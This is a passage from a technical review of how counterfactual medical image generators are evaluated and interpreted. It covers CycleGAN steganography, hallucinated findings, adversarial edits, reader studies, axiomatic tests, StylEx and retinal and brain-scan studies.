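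SCALE edits features of the encoder's embeddings, and the diffusion model receives the edited embedding as an instruction. The study therefore shows which instructions make the diffusion model generate tumour-like tissue. It does not examine the diffusion model's own activations, so it does not show how the model turns the instruction into crowded glands, or whether it represents tumour separately from other properties of the tissue.

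### Medical image generators remain largely unexplored

A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) inside medical image generators returned five results, but none was such a study. The search did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a study may exist.

A shortage of data could be an obstacle. Surkov and colleagues had 384 million activation vectors for each block, whereas 10,000 X-rays with activations on a 16 by 16 grid would give 2.56 million per denoising step. Researchers could use activations from many steps, but these would come from the same patients. They could also generate more X-rays, as Surkov and colleagues did for their training images, but a generator that often copies its training scans would add little variety.

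If a model takes a disease label, researchers could start by running it on the same healthy scans with the same noise, first with the label "healthy" and then with "diseased", and recording which SAE features change. Keeping the patient fixed avoids differences in age between the groups of scans, though the model may still associate the label with confounders from its training data. Researchers could then try steering the features that change most, using equally active but unrelated features as a control. If lesions appear only with the first set, those features would be a starting point for tracing the circuit that produces them.

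## Testing whether an edited image shows disease or something else

Studies of disease directions and features end with someone judging whether disease has appeared in an edited image. An edit can pass that judgement for the wrong reasons. It may contain hidden information about the original image, a finding the patient would never have had, or a pattern that only a classifier responds to. It may also make the patient look older.

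### Information hidden in the edited image

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that CycleGAN satisfies its cycle loss by hiding the original image in a pattern too faint to see. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When they turned a photograph into a map and back, black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. Raising the map's contrast revealed fine variation in areas that had looked uniform.

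The training objective rewards the first generator for hiding details of the photograph in the map. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to restore the photograph. The cycle loss still penalizes every missing detail, while the discriminator penalizes only maps that look unreal. The generator can satisfy both by encoding the details as faint variations in brightness. For instance, if plain grey has a brightness of 200 out of 255, the first generator could write 199 for a dark roof and 201 for a light one, and the second could learn to tell them apart.

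Chu and colleagues exposed the pattern by adding random noise z to the map before the return trip. With G for the generator from photograph to map and F for the one back, they measured

V = average of ‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁

Across 50 photographs, V was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of about three brightness levels. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail, not in the visible roads and blocks.

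These experiments did not use medical images, but healthy and diseased scans have the same imbalance. A CycleGAN that removes lesions and then restores them has to record where they were, and a healthy scan has no visible place for that information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *StegoGAN* that the generator can then satisfy the cycle loss only by hiding the information. When the cycle starts from a healthy scan, the generator has to store the tissue that the new lesion covers.

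When Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph, the map generated from the photograph changed far beyond the tree. Likewise, an image of the differences between an original scan and a medical CycleGAN's edited version could show hidden information as well as disease.

To check whether the edited scan hides information about the original, researchers can add about 1% noise to it, run it back through F and see whether F still recovers the original. They should also add the same noise to real diseased scans, because F may be sensitive to noise in general. The test would miss information stored in features that survive the noise, such as slightly altered vessel shapes.

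Wu and colleagues list ways to prevent a network from hiding information in the translated image during training, including blurring, compressing or adding noise to that image. Their own method passes the information that has no counterpart through a separate channel inside the network, so the image doesn't have to carry it.

### Findings that the generator invents or erases

A generator trained to match a set of images also tends to match how often a finding occurs in that set. Cohen, Luck and Honari tested this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), using two types of synthetic brain MRI, FLAIR and T1. Translating FLAIR to T1 should change the contrast but leave any tumour in place.

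Researchers varied the share of tumour images in the T1 training set across 11 levels, from 0% to 100%. At each level, they trained three networks, for 33 models in all: a CycleGAN, an adversarial network trained on matched pairs, and a network that only minimizes pixel errors on matched pairs. For the CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR images always had tumours. They then translated 300 new slices, 53% of which had tumours, and used a classifier to detect tumours in the results.

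As the share of tumour images in the CycleGAN's T1 training set rose, so did the share of translated images that the classifier labelled as showing tumours. In the paper's examples, a CycleGAN trained on tumour-free T1 images removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour images added them to healthy brains. The adversarial network trained on matched pairs kept the labels more stable, but its pixel errors still depended on the training mix. The network without an adversarial loss was the most consistent, and failed mainly when translating images with tumours after training on none.

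The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Cohen and colleagues also had the true T1 image of every slice. In some cases the classifier was right about all 33 translations of a slice, yet the tumour seemed to shrink or grow as the training mix changed. Checking only whether a finding is present would miss these changes in size.

A healthy-to-diseased model is supposed to add disease, so the same problem would show up in other findings. Suppose 30% of the diseased training patients also have fluid around the lung and none of the healthy ones do. A generator that matches the diseased set must add fluid to about 30% of its outputs. The adversarial loss does not specify which patients should get it, so fluid in one patient's edited X-ray is poor evidence about that patient.

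The most direct test is to retrain the model on data with a different share of fluid and see whether its outputs change to match. Measuring other findings before and after editing is easier, but catches only the findings that someone thought to measure. If experts have outlined a finding that should stay, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a loss to preserve it in that area.

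### Patterns that only a classifier responds to

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's prediction. The changes work because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 pixel values in a retinal photograph, scaled from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the values with positive weights by 0.004, about one brightness level, and lowering the rest by the same amount increases the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. That can raise the predicted probability of disease from 5% to 95%.

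Searching for the smallest change that makes a classifier label an image "diseased" can produce an adversarial example, because a real lesion is often a bigger change than necessary. This explains the faint lesions that Ilanchezian and colleagues got with an ordinary classifier.

Ilanchezian and colleagues addressed this by training a robust classifier. They searched for small image changes that altered its predictions, and penalized the difference between the predictions before and after each change. Faint patterns then have less influence, and the classifier's gradient points towards visible structures such as bleeds. However, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier. To limit this loss, they combined the two classifiers. They used the robust gradient where it lay within a cone around the ordinary classifier's gradient, and otherwise replaced it with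 the nearest direction in the cone.

The share of edits that change the guiding classifier's prediction is a poor measure of edit quality. With three of the penalties on image changes that Ilanchezian and colleagues tried, the classifier labelled 96% to 100% of the edited healthy photographs as diseased, however mild the lesions looked.

A second classifier can help detect patterns that raise only the first classifier's disease score. It should have a different architecture and be trained on images from different patients, preferably at another hospital. Researchers should also compare its scores for edited images with its scores for real diseased ones. Scores well above the real range suggest that the edit has exaggerated the disease.

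### What specialists noticed in the retinal images

Human readers are less sensitive than a classifier to faint patterns. In the realism test by Ilanchezian and colleagues, readers saw three photographs, either all healthy or all diseased, for up to 20 seconds. They did little better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval for their share of correct answers was 31.7% to 41.1%, which includes the 33% expected by chance.

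The study included a control that makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for that result. Half of the questions used an older method that edits the pixels without a diffusion model. Ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of those images and AI researchers 80.6%, so the readers could recognise a poor edit.

The program did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted edited scans more often than chance in all four classes, and identified 66.7% of those edited to look normal. In those scans, the program had filled cavities with plausible tissue but had not restored the thickness of the retina's layers. When it added drusen (deposits under the retina), the bumps were too regular. A program that produces realistic small lesions in photographs may therefore still be unable to handle diseases that change the shape of a whole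 structure.

In the second test, five ophthalmologists graded images as healthy or diseased. This test is weaker evidence that the model can add disease than its main results suggest. Only ten of the 20 generated images were healthy photographs with disease added, and the other ten were diseased photographs edited to look healthy. The graders did almost as well on generated images as on real ones, but the confidence interval for their success rate on generated images is wide, from about 64% to 88%. One author was among the graders, and three authors took part in the realism test.

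Readers can also miss serious faults. A program that returned another patient's real photograph would get a perfect score on the realism test, so the test cannot detect when a model is reproducing patients it has memorised. When readers compare an edit only with edits from weaker methods, as in most of SCALE's pathologist review, they can judge which is better but not whether either is right. In a more informative test, readers would see a mix of real and edited images, list every finding and estimate the patient's age, without being told what the edits were meant to add.

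### Unwanted changes to the patient

Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, tested whether edits to chest X-rays also changed the patient's apparent race and age. Their model, InstructX2X, follows written instructions to add a finding, remove it or change its severity. They trained it on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, and aligned each pair by rotating, scaling and shifting the images.

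To keep the rest of the image unchanged, InstructX2X first works out where to edit:

1. It adds noise to the encoded X-ray and predicts that noise twice, once with the instruction and once with an empty one. The size of the difference shows where the instruction matters.
2. It multiplies this map by a mask of the places where radiologists had marked the same finding in other patients.
3. It edits only where the product exceeds a threshold, and keeps the original everywhere else.

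Min and colleagues compared it with several other programs. RoentGen draws an X-ray from a written report, RadEdit edits within masks, and BiomedJourney uses descriptions of how the patient's condition changed. Separate networks then estimated disease, race and age from the images. The disease score is the AUC for five findings listed in the report on the patient's real later X-ray. The race score is also an AUC, and the age score is the correlation between estimated and recorded age. All are multiplied by 100:

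| Images | Disease | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real later X-rays | 84.7 | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| RoentGen | 84.5 | 53.2 | 18.6 |
| RadEdit | 82.8 | 80.3 | 48.2 |
| BiomedJourney | 81.3 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
| InstructX2X without region limits | 83.5 | 96.2 | 82.0 |
| InstructX2X | 83.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 |

RoentGen would rank first if generators were judged only on the disease score. It never receives the original X-ray, so it cannot preserve the patient's other features, and its low race and age scores are unsurprising. The comparison with RadEdit and BiomedJourney is more informative because both start from the patient's own image.

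The age score is a correlation, so it would not change if an edit made every patient look exactly ten years older. Similarly, an AUC does not change if every image's score shifts by the same amount. To detect such a shift, researchers should subtract the estimate for each original image from the estimate for its edited version and report the average difference. The scores also don't cover sex.

Limiting the region raised the race and age scores only slightly in this version, so most of the preservation came from training. Limiting the region helped more in the first version, *InstructX2X* (2025), where it raised the race score from 90.4 to 98.8 and the age score from 76.2 to 83.9. The later version had more training pairs and longer training, which may explain the difference.

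Region limits cannot prevent unwanted changes inside the permitted area. In their reply to reviewers of the 2025 paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that the masks may also miss disease in unusual places. The limits discard whatever the network would have changed outside the permitted area, so anyone studying what a generator has learned should examine the unrestricted output.

Two radiologists rated 40 edits from the first version. They were not blinded, because they saw the original, the edited image and a map of the edited regions together. On average, they gave the edits 3.59 out of 5 for quality and the maps 3.45. One reviewer called this assessment limited and the scores not very strong.

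#### Comparing an edit with the patient's later scan

Min and colleagues used the later X-rays for labels and a reference score. A stricter test would compare each edit with that patient's own later scan, for example by the side, size and position of the fluid. As a control, it would also compare the edit with later scans of other patients who have the same finding. If the edit is no more similar to the patient's own scan than to the others, the model has probably drawn a typical case rather than predicted this patient's disease.

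A mismatch between the edited image and one patient's later scan proves little, because the later scan differs from the earlier one in more than the disease, and the disease could have developed in other ways. The comparison is useful only over many patients.

Surgery gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. *MedEBench* (2025) contains 1,182 pairs of images taken before and after operations, with outlines of the region that should change. It measures whether the rest of the image stayed the same, but uses AI models that read images and text to judge the edit itself, and these models can make mistakes.

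### Three formal tests, and what passes them

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three properties that hold in every causal model into tests that do not require the true counterfactual. Let f(x, c, c′) be the edited version of image x when its causes, such as disease and age, change from c to c′.

- **Composition:** an edit that changes nothing should return the original. The error is the distance between x and f(x, c, c).
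- **Reversibility:** editing and then editing back should return the original. The error is the distance between x and f(f(x, c, c′), c′, c).
- **Effectiveness:** the edited image should show the requested value. A classifier or another measuring program has to estimate this.

Take one-number scans again, with healthy values following N(0,1) and diseased ones N(2,1), and a classifier that answers "diseased" above 1. It gives that answer for 84% of real diseased scans. Four models would score as follows on healthy patients:

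| Model | Average composition error | Average reversibility error | Classified as diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the scan unchanged | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Draws a random scan from the requested group | 1.13 | 1.13 | 84% |
| Shift, x + 2 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Flip, 2 − x | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Researchers must use the tests together to detect the flaws in the first two models. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point about a model that leaves the image unchanged, and concludes that the tests can show which model is best only if one model scores highest on all three.

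The shift and the flip get identical scores, so a model can pass all three tests with the wrong transformation. The three properties guarantee only that the answers are consistent with some causal model, and the shift and the flip each fit one. This does not contradict *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), which describes the properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model.

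In Monteiro and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, a program that returned its input unchanged had no composition or reversibility error, but only 10.5% of its outputs showed the requested digit. A variational autoencoder without its encoder, which ignores the original image, produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time but had a composition error of 19.0. With the encoder, the composition error was 6.0 after one empty edit and 17.4 after ten. The error after ten edits was close to that of the model that ignores the original, so the repeated edits had removed nearly everything specific to the original image. Repeating an empty edit can therefore reveal a gradual loss that is hard to detect after one edit.

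Improving one score can worsen another. In a face model with 42 sets of latent variables, reusing all of them from the original image gave a composition error of 3.7 and a score of 0.85 out of 1 for adding or removing a smile. Reusing only eight sets raised the smile score to 0.93 but also increased the composition error to 20.9.

Effectiveness depends on the program that measures it. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the measuring programs on data in which colour was correlated with digit, the programs' accuracy on unbiased digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to break the correlation raised accuracy to 96.7%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is reassuring for comparisons but not for the absolute scores. Resampling requires every combination of the two correlated features to occur in the data, so it would not help if every diseased patient had a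 pacemaker.

Pixel distances can hide the loss of small findings. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures composition and reversibility by absolute pixel differences, as many papers do. If an edit erases a ten-pixel microaneurysm from a 224 by 224 greyscale image by changing each of its pixels by 0.5, the average difference is only 0.0001. Hidden patterns in the edited image make reversibility look better than it is. Researchers can add faint noise to the edited image before editing it back to see how much of the score depends on these patterns.

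*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not report composition for its guided diffusion models because it considers the test ill-defined under guidance. With a guidance strength above 1, even an edit from "healthy" to "healthy" changes the image, pushing it towards what the model associates with that label. Such an edit is still a useful control because it shows which changes can appear without adding disease. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter version of composition, which compares making several edits one after another with making them all at once. For example, adding disease and then ten years of age should give the same image as adding both together.

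### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly and colleagues object to generators because an edited image can pass these tests without showing which network is responsible for the change. Their method trains no generator and instead takes pixel values from a similar diseased image. A program called ReX selects those pixels by covering parts of the diseased image and checking whether the classifier's label stays the same. In the version that worked best, the selected pixels must be enough for the classifier to label the image diseased, and covering them must change the label. The method first edits a small rectangle of the healthy image, then tries a larger one if the label does not change within a set distance from the original image.

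Kelly and colleagues tested their method against GANterfactual and MoPaDi on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labeled negative. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the classifier's label and stayed within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Their method succeeded for 85% of brain slices within a distance of 0.25, and for 67% of skin photographs within 0.48. It did better than both generators at small distances, but they succeeded more often on the skin photographs at larger distances.

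They also measured how much the edited images differed from one another. GANterfactual's outputs resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests that it made nearly the same change to every patient's image. Any developer of a healthy-to-diseased model could run this check, ideally comparing the edited images with real diseased ones.

The comparison favours small edits by design, so an adversarial example would also score very well. Kelly and colleagues restrict the new pixel values to ones that mattered in a real diseased image, but do not require the result to look like disease. They also ran both generators with default settings, although GANterfactual was designed for chest X-rays and MoPaDi for tissue slides, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. No one has yet tested whether clinicians find the edits useful for checking a classifier. The method's results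 also depend on choices such as the reference images, the shape of the rectangle and the value that ReX uses to cover pixels.

Defenders of generators could make three arguments. First, someone who wants to find out what a generator has learned about a disease is studying the generator itself, not using it to explain something else. Second, for a diffuse disease such as pneumonia, a change inside one rectangle may poorly describe what the classifier responds to. Third, a classifier may respond arbitrarily to a patch unlike anything in its training data, whereas a realistic edit shows how it behaves on images it might encounter. Kelly and colleagues would probably accept the first argument, since they distinguish checking a classifier from simulating disease. They could reply to the third that an auditor needs to know if a classifier responds arbitrarily to a meaningless patch.

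Researchers can also measure how much the classifier and the diffusion model each contribute by changing one and keeping the other. In the retinal study, swapping only the classifier changed how clear the lesions were. The older method, which used a robust classifier and no diffusion model, left wave-like artefacts around the lesions, so the diffusion model seems to supply much of the realism. An edited retina therefore reflects both networks, and a claim about the classifier alone needs a check that does not involve the diffusion model.

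## Turning the transformation into a rule people can state

An edited image shows how a model changes one patient's image. To learn about the disease, researchers have to work out what the edits have in common, describe it in words or measurements, and check the description on real images. They have tried this with retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Most wanted to explain a classifier, so their rules describe how two groups of images differ, and only indirectly how a generator turns one into the other.

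### Diabetic macular edema: from edits to average colours

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. Doctors diagnose it reliably with OCT scans, which show how thick the retina is. Screening programmes usually rely on cheaper colour photographs, which don't show thickness, so graders look for hard exudates, the yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. This method misses many cases and raises many false alarms.

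*Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan et al., 2020) starts from an earlier result. Two networks with the same architecture learned from the same photographs, but with different labels. The network trained on labels from experts who had graded the photographs detected edema with an AUC of 0.74, while the one trained on labels from experts who had read OCT scans reached 0.85. The photographs therefore contained information about edema that the experts grading them were not using, and nobody knew what it was.

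#### Finding the place

The collection held 7,072 photographs, each with an OCT scan taken at the same time. The networks received only the photographs and the labels. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained their own copy of the better classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.847.

They then cut circles of different sizes out of every photograph. Some circles were centred on the fovea, the dark spot in the middle of the macula, and others on the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They trained a new classifier on each of 16 cropped versions of the collection. Retraining matters because a network trained only on whole photographs may fail on a cropped one simply because it looks unfamiliar. Most of the information came from the area around the fovea.

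Saliency maps, which colour the regions that most influence a prediction, were consistent with this in the examples shown. The classifier trained on OCT labels relied on the macula, and the one trained on experts' gradings relied on the yellow deposits. But neither the crops nor the maps showed how the macula differed in eyes with edema.

#### Finding the change

To find out, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate between photographs with and without edema, using the adversarial and cycle losses described earlier. They added a direct path to each generator that carries every input pixel to the same place in the output, and had the rest of the network compute a change to add to the image instead of redrawing it. These modifications let the generators quickly learn to leave irrelevant pixels alone.

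They kept the classifier out of this training so that the generators could not learn to plant signals for it, and used it only afterwards as a check. The change around the fovea was too faint to notice after one edit, so they fed each edited image back into the same generator, up to four times. These are the classifier's results on 200 photographs, about half of them with edema:

| Passes through the generator | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
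|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.746 to 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.294 to 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.139 to 0.241 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.087 to 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.060 to 0.156 |

The AUC of 0.106 means that the edits worked, although an AUC below 0.5 usually means that a classifier does worse than guessing. Every photograph kept its original label when the generators translated it to the opposite class, so the AUC is the probability that an eye that originally had edema still gets a higher edema score than one that did not. The originally healthy eye gets the higher score in about 89% of pairs.

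If the edits had exactly swapped the two groups' scores, the AUC would have gone from 0.804 to 0.196. One pass falls well short of this, two come close, and three and four overshoot it. The most heavily edited photographs therefore show the direction of the change but exaggerate its size.

The edits that added edema consistently introduced yellow deposits and brightened the fovea. The reverse edits removed deposits and darkened the fovea. The deposits were expected, but the brightening was new. Narayanaswamy and colleagues believe that the darkening accentuates the dip in the retina at the fovea. Brightening would then be consistent with swelling that fills the dip, though they did not test this.

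Repeated passes would also amplify a confounder or an artefact, so a pattern that stands out after four passes is only a hypothesis.

#### Testing the rule

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the hypothesis without generated images. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea in each real photograph and averaged the red, green and blue values inside each circle, which gives 30 numbers. They give the spacing as 5 mm, but that cannot be a distance on the retina, because the largest circle would be about four times as wide as the eyeball. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose the scale.

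They then trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with a single hidden layer, on these numbers, with and without a yes-or-no entry for the presence of deposits.

| Input | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colours | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of deposits | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |

The large network's AUC was 0.847, and the best simple classifier's was 0.822. Since chance is 0.5, the simple classifier keeps about 93% of the network's margin over chance. The linear version, which a person could write down as a list of weights, keeps 90%.

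Both percentages depend on the choice of network. A version that also learned to predict other information about the patient reached 0.89, and the best simple classifier keeps only 83% of that margin. The simple classifiers' results come from the photographs used for tuning, so they may be slightly too high.

Even so, including colours near the fovea raises the AUC from 0.741 to 0.822, so they add information about swelling that the deposits do not provide. Anyone with labelled photographs can check this without trusting the CycleGAN. It is harder to say whether the large network uses the same information, because two classifiers can have nearly the same AUC and make their mistakes on different patients. Researchers could compare the two classifiers' scores patient by patient, or make the colours around the fovea uniform and measure how much the network's AUC falls.

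The rule also does not describe how the CycleGAN makes its edits. The generator has to locate the fovea and compute how much to brighten it, and it has to determine where to add deposits. The colour averages do not show how it does this, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not examine the generator's activations.

A rule about the transformation itself would have to predict the edit from the unedited photograph. If T(x) − x is the change that the generator makes and r(x) is the change that the rule predicts, the share of the edit that the rule explains is

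1 − ‖(T(x) − x) − r(x)‖² / ‖T(x) − x‖²

Suppose the generator brightens one pixel in the fovea by 10 levels and draws a deposit that brightens another pixel by 30. A rule that predicts 8 levels at the fovea but not where deposits go leaves a squared error of 2² + 30² = 904 out of a total squared change of 10² + 30² = 1,000, so it explains less than 10% of the edit. A rule can therefore detect a disease nearly as well as a network does and still describe poorly how a generator draws it.

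### StylEx: one attribute at a time

In the macular edema study, deposits and foveal brightening appeared together in a single edit. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, point out that a striking change can hide a subtle one in such edits. Their method, StylEx, separates the changes in four steps:

1. Train a classifier for the task, and continue only if it performs well.
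2. Train a StyleGAN, together with an encoder, to reproduce the training images. The loss penalizes differences in appearance, and also differences in how the classifier responds to the original and the reproduction.
3. Raise and lower each number in the generator's style space by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Keep the numbers that change the classifier's prediction most often, and discard those that push it in opposite directions.
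4. Show a panel of experts what each remaining number does to a set of images, and ask them what has changed and why it might accompany the label.

The classifier matters in step 2 because an ordinary StyleGAN could leave out a small sign of disease without making its images look much worse.

Lang and colleagues tried StylEx on eight tasks. The table gives some of the attributes that raised the classifier's prediction, with the panel's view of each:

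| Image | Task | AUC | Attribute | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known |
| Outer eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Thicker eyeliner | Confounded |
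| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | Exposure of the image | Probably confounded |
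| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |

The known attributes serve as a check on the method. Doctors diagnose one type of cataract by spokes in the lens, and StylEx found these spokes without being told to look for them. The possible discoveries are less secure. Lang and colleagues set an AUC of roughly 0.8 as the standard for a classifier worth explaining, but the classifier that led to the pale eyelid margin finding reached only 0.702, the lowest of the eight. They suggest the paleness may reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes.

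The panel included machine learning engineers and social scientists as well as doctors, because a doctor alone might look for a biological explanation where there is none. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, and this could explain the link between the two. The eyeliner attribute also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female, which supports this explanation.

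Explaining another attribute required knowing how the photographs had been collected. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted likelihood of poorly controlled blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remain are therefore unusually healthy.

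The panel was wary of interpreting a social difference between racial groups as a biological one. Average bone density differs between these groups, which could explain why the bones stood out more. But the data did not record nutrition or environmental exposures, so the panel declined to say what caused the difference.

Even a visible attribute can be hard to describe. Lang and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the classifier associates overexposed chest X-rays with abnormality, and in another part that it associates underexposed ones with abnormality. In either case, the panel's explanation was that hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and the exposure of those images varies more. For some other attributes, the experts could see a change but could not describe it.

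The panel's judgements are hypotheses, and several of its members co-wrote the paper. Lang and colleagues did not turn the attributes into measurements and test them on new images, unlike Narayanaswamy and colleagues, who did so with the colours around the fovea.

### Sex differences in the retina: testing hypotheses on new images

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a test in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's, which ophthalmologists cannot do. Delavari and colleagues trained a network to do this on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUC of 0.658 on one set of test photographs and 0.728 on another.

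They did not train an image translator. Instead, they used saliency maps and a method that repeatedly alters a photograph to increase the network's response for "male" or "female". The photographs altered towards "male" gained vessel-like tubes and a more distinct optic disc. Delavari and colleagues did not treat these pictures as evidence. They used them to write down 14 specific predictions, for example that men's vessels have more branches, and then tested the predictions on photographs that had played no part in training:

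- On 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 measurements differed significantly in the predicted direction.
- On another 400, five of those nine differed again, after a correction for the number of tests.

The second round matters because 14 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.7 false positives on average even if men's and women's retinas were identical. In the confirmed results, men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around men's optic discs was darker. The first three are nearly the same finding, so they should not count as three discoveries.

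The differences are also small. The earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), which used a different network for the hypotheses, reports the same five differences, with effect sizes between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly paired man and woman would differ in the expected direction only 55% to 58% of the time.

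Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person had to pick the man's retina from a man's and a woman's shown side by side. Before training, the two groups were right 51.6% and 52.0% of the time. After about 15 minutes of training, both were right about 66% of the time, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024).

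The share of correct choices between two images is comparable to an AUC, so people did about as well as the network had on its harder test set. However, their training combined a description of the differences with 50 practice pairs and feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from cues they picked up during practice rather than from the stated rule.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93, close to the 0.939 in Lang and colleagues' study. Five small differences are unlikely to account for what these networks use, which leaves much unexplained.

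Other research supports one of the five. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which clinicians chose the measurements without a network and reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's retinas had higher green and blue values, which fits the darker area around the optic disc in men. Delavari and colleagues caution that the clinicians tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. A later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, examines diseased eyes, so it does not replicate the findings in healthy ones.

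### Brain scans: edits that can only change shape

A generator can also produce edits that are already measurements. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* (Arudkar, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease in brain MRI. It can change a scan only through a displacement field, which gives the direction and distance that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) moves. The field must be smooth and reversible, so tissue can move, stretch or shrink but not tear, fold or appear from nowhere.

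Researchers can calculate volume changes from such a field. The Jacobian determinant at each point is the factor by which a tiny cube of tissue changes in volume. If the cube grows by 10% in two directions and stays the same in the third, the factor is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 1.21, a 21% increase in volume. The generator is trained to change the classifier's output and to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, with penalties for large or abrupt displacements.

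#### A simulated disease with a known answer

Arudkar and colleagues first tested the method on a made-up disease. Each "diseased" scan had either shrunken white matter in the cerebellum or a deformed right ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. A classifier detected this disease with 99.8% accuracy, and the generator's edits almost always changed the classifier's prediction.

The edits were in the right places, but the average edit from healthy to diseased contained only one of the two deformations. One deformation is enough to make a scan count as diseased, so a generator that has to change a classifier's prediction can succeed without learning the other. The same could happen with a real disease that takes several forms, and the success rate would not reveal the omission.

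In the other direction, the average edit contained both deformations. When applied to individual diseased scans, it changed the classifier's prediction in only 37.7% of cases, compared with 100% for edits made for each scan. Averaging makes a transformation easier to describe but can remove changes that an individual scan needs. A large gap between the two success rates suggests that a single rule does not describe the transformation for every patient.

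#### Parkinson's disease

The Parkinson's classifier was less accurate, at 77.9% on the test scans. The generator changed the classification in every case, mainly by altering the brainstem, the cerebellum and the ventricles. Arudkar and colleagues divided the brain into five regions and tested whether editing each one was necessary or sufficient to change the classification, much as Barez and colleagues propose for parts of a network. Editing only the region containing the midbrain was enough for 93.2% of healthy scans and 99.2% of Parkinson's scans. But when that region was left out, the edit failed in at most 4.2% of cases, because the changes elsewhere were usually enough.

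A readable edit makes it easier to notice when the explanation is wrong. Arudkar and colleagues report that the brainstem expanded when the generator turned healthy scans into Parkinson's scans, yet they conclude that the classifier had learned brainstem shrinkage, a known sign of the disease. The direction of the displacement field might explain the conflict. If the field records where each output voxel comes from, a factor above 1 means tissue has shrunk. But then the reported expansion of the ventricles would also be shrinkage, and ventricles normally enlarge as the brain loses tissue. Whether these regions grew or shrank needs checking before anyone uses the result.

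Some of the learned transformation may also reflect which research project the scans came from rather than the disease. All the Parkinson's scans came from one project, while about five in six of the healthy training scans came from two others, and differences between scanners can slightly distort the shape of a brain.

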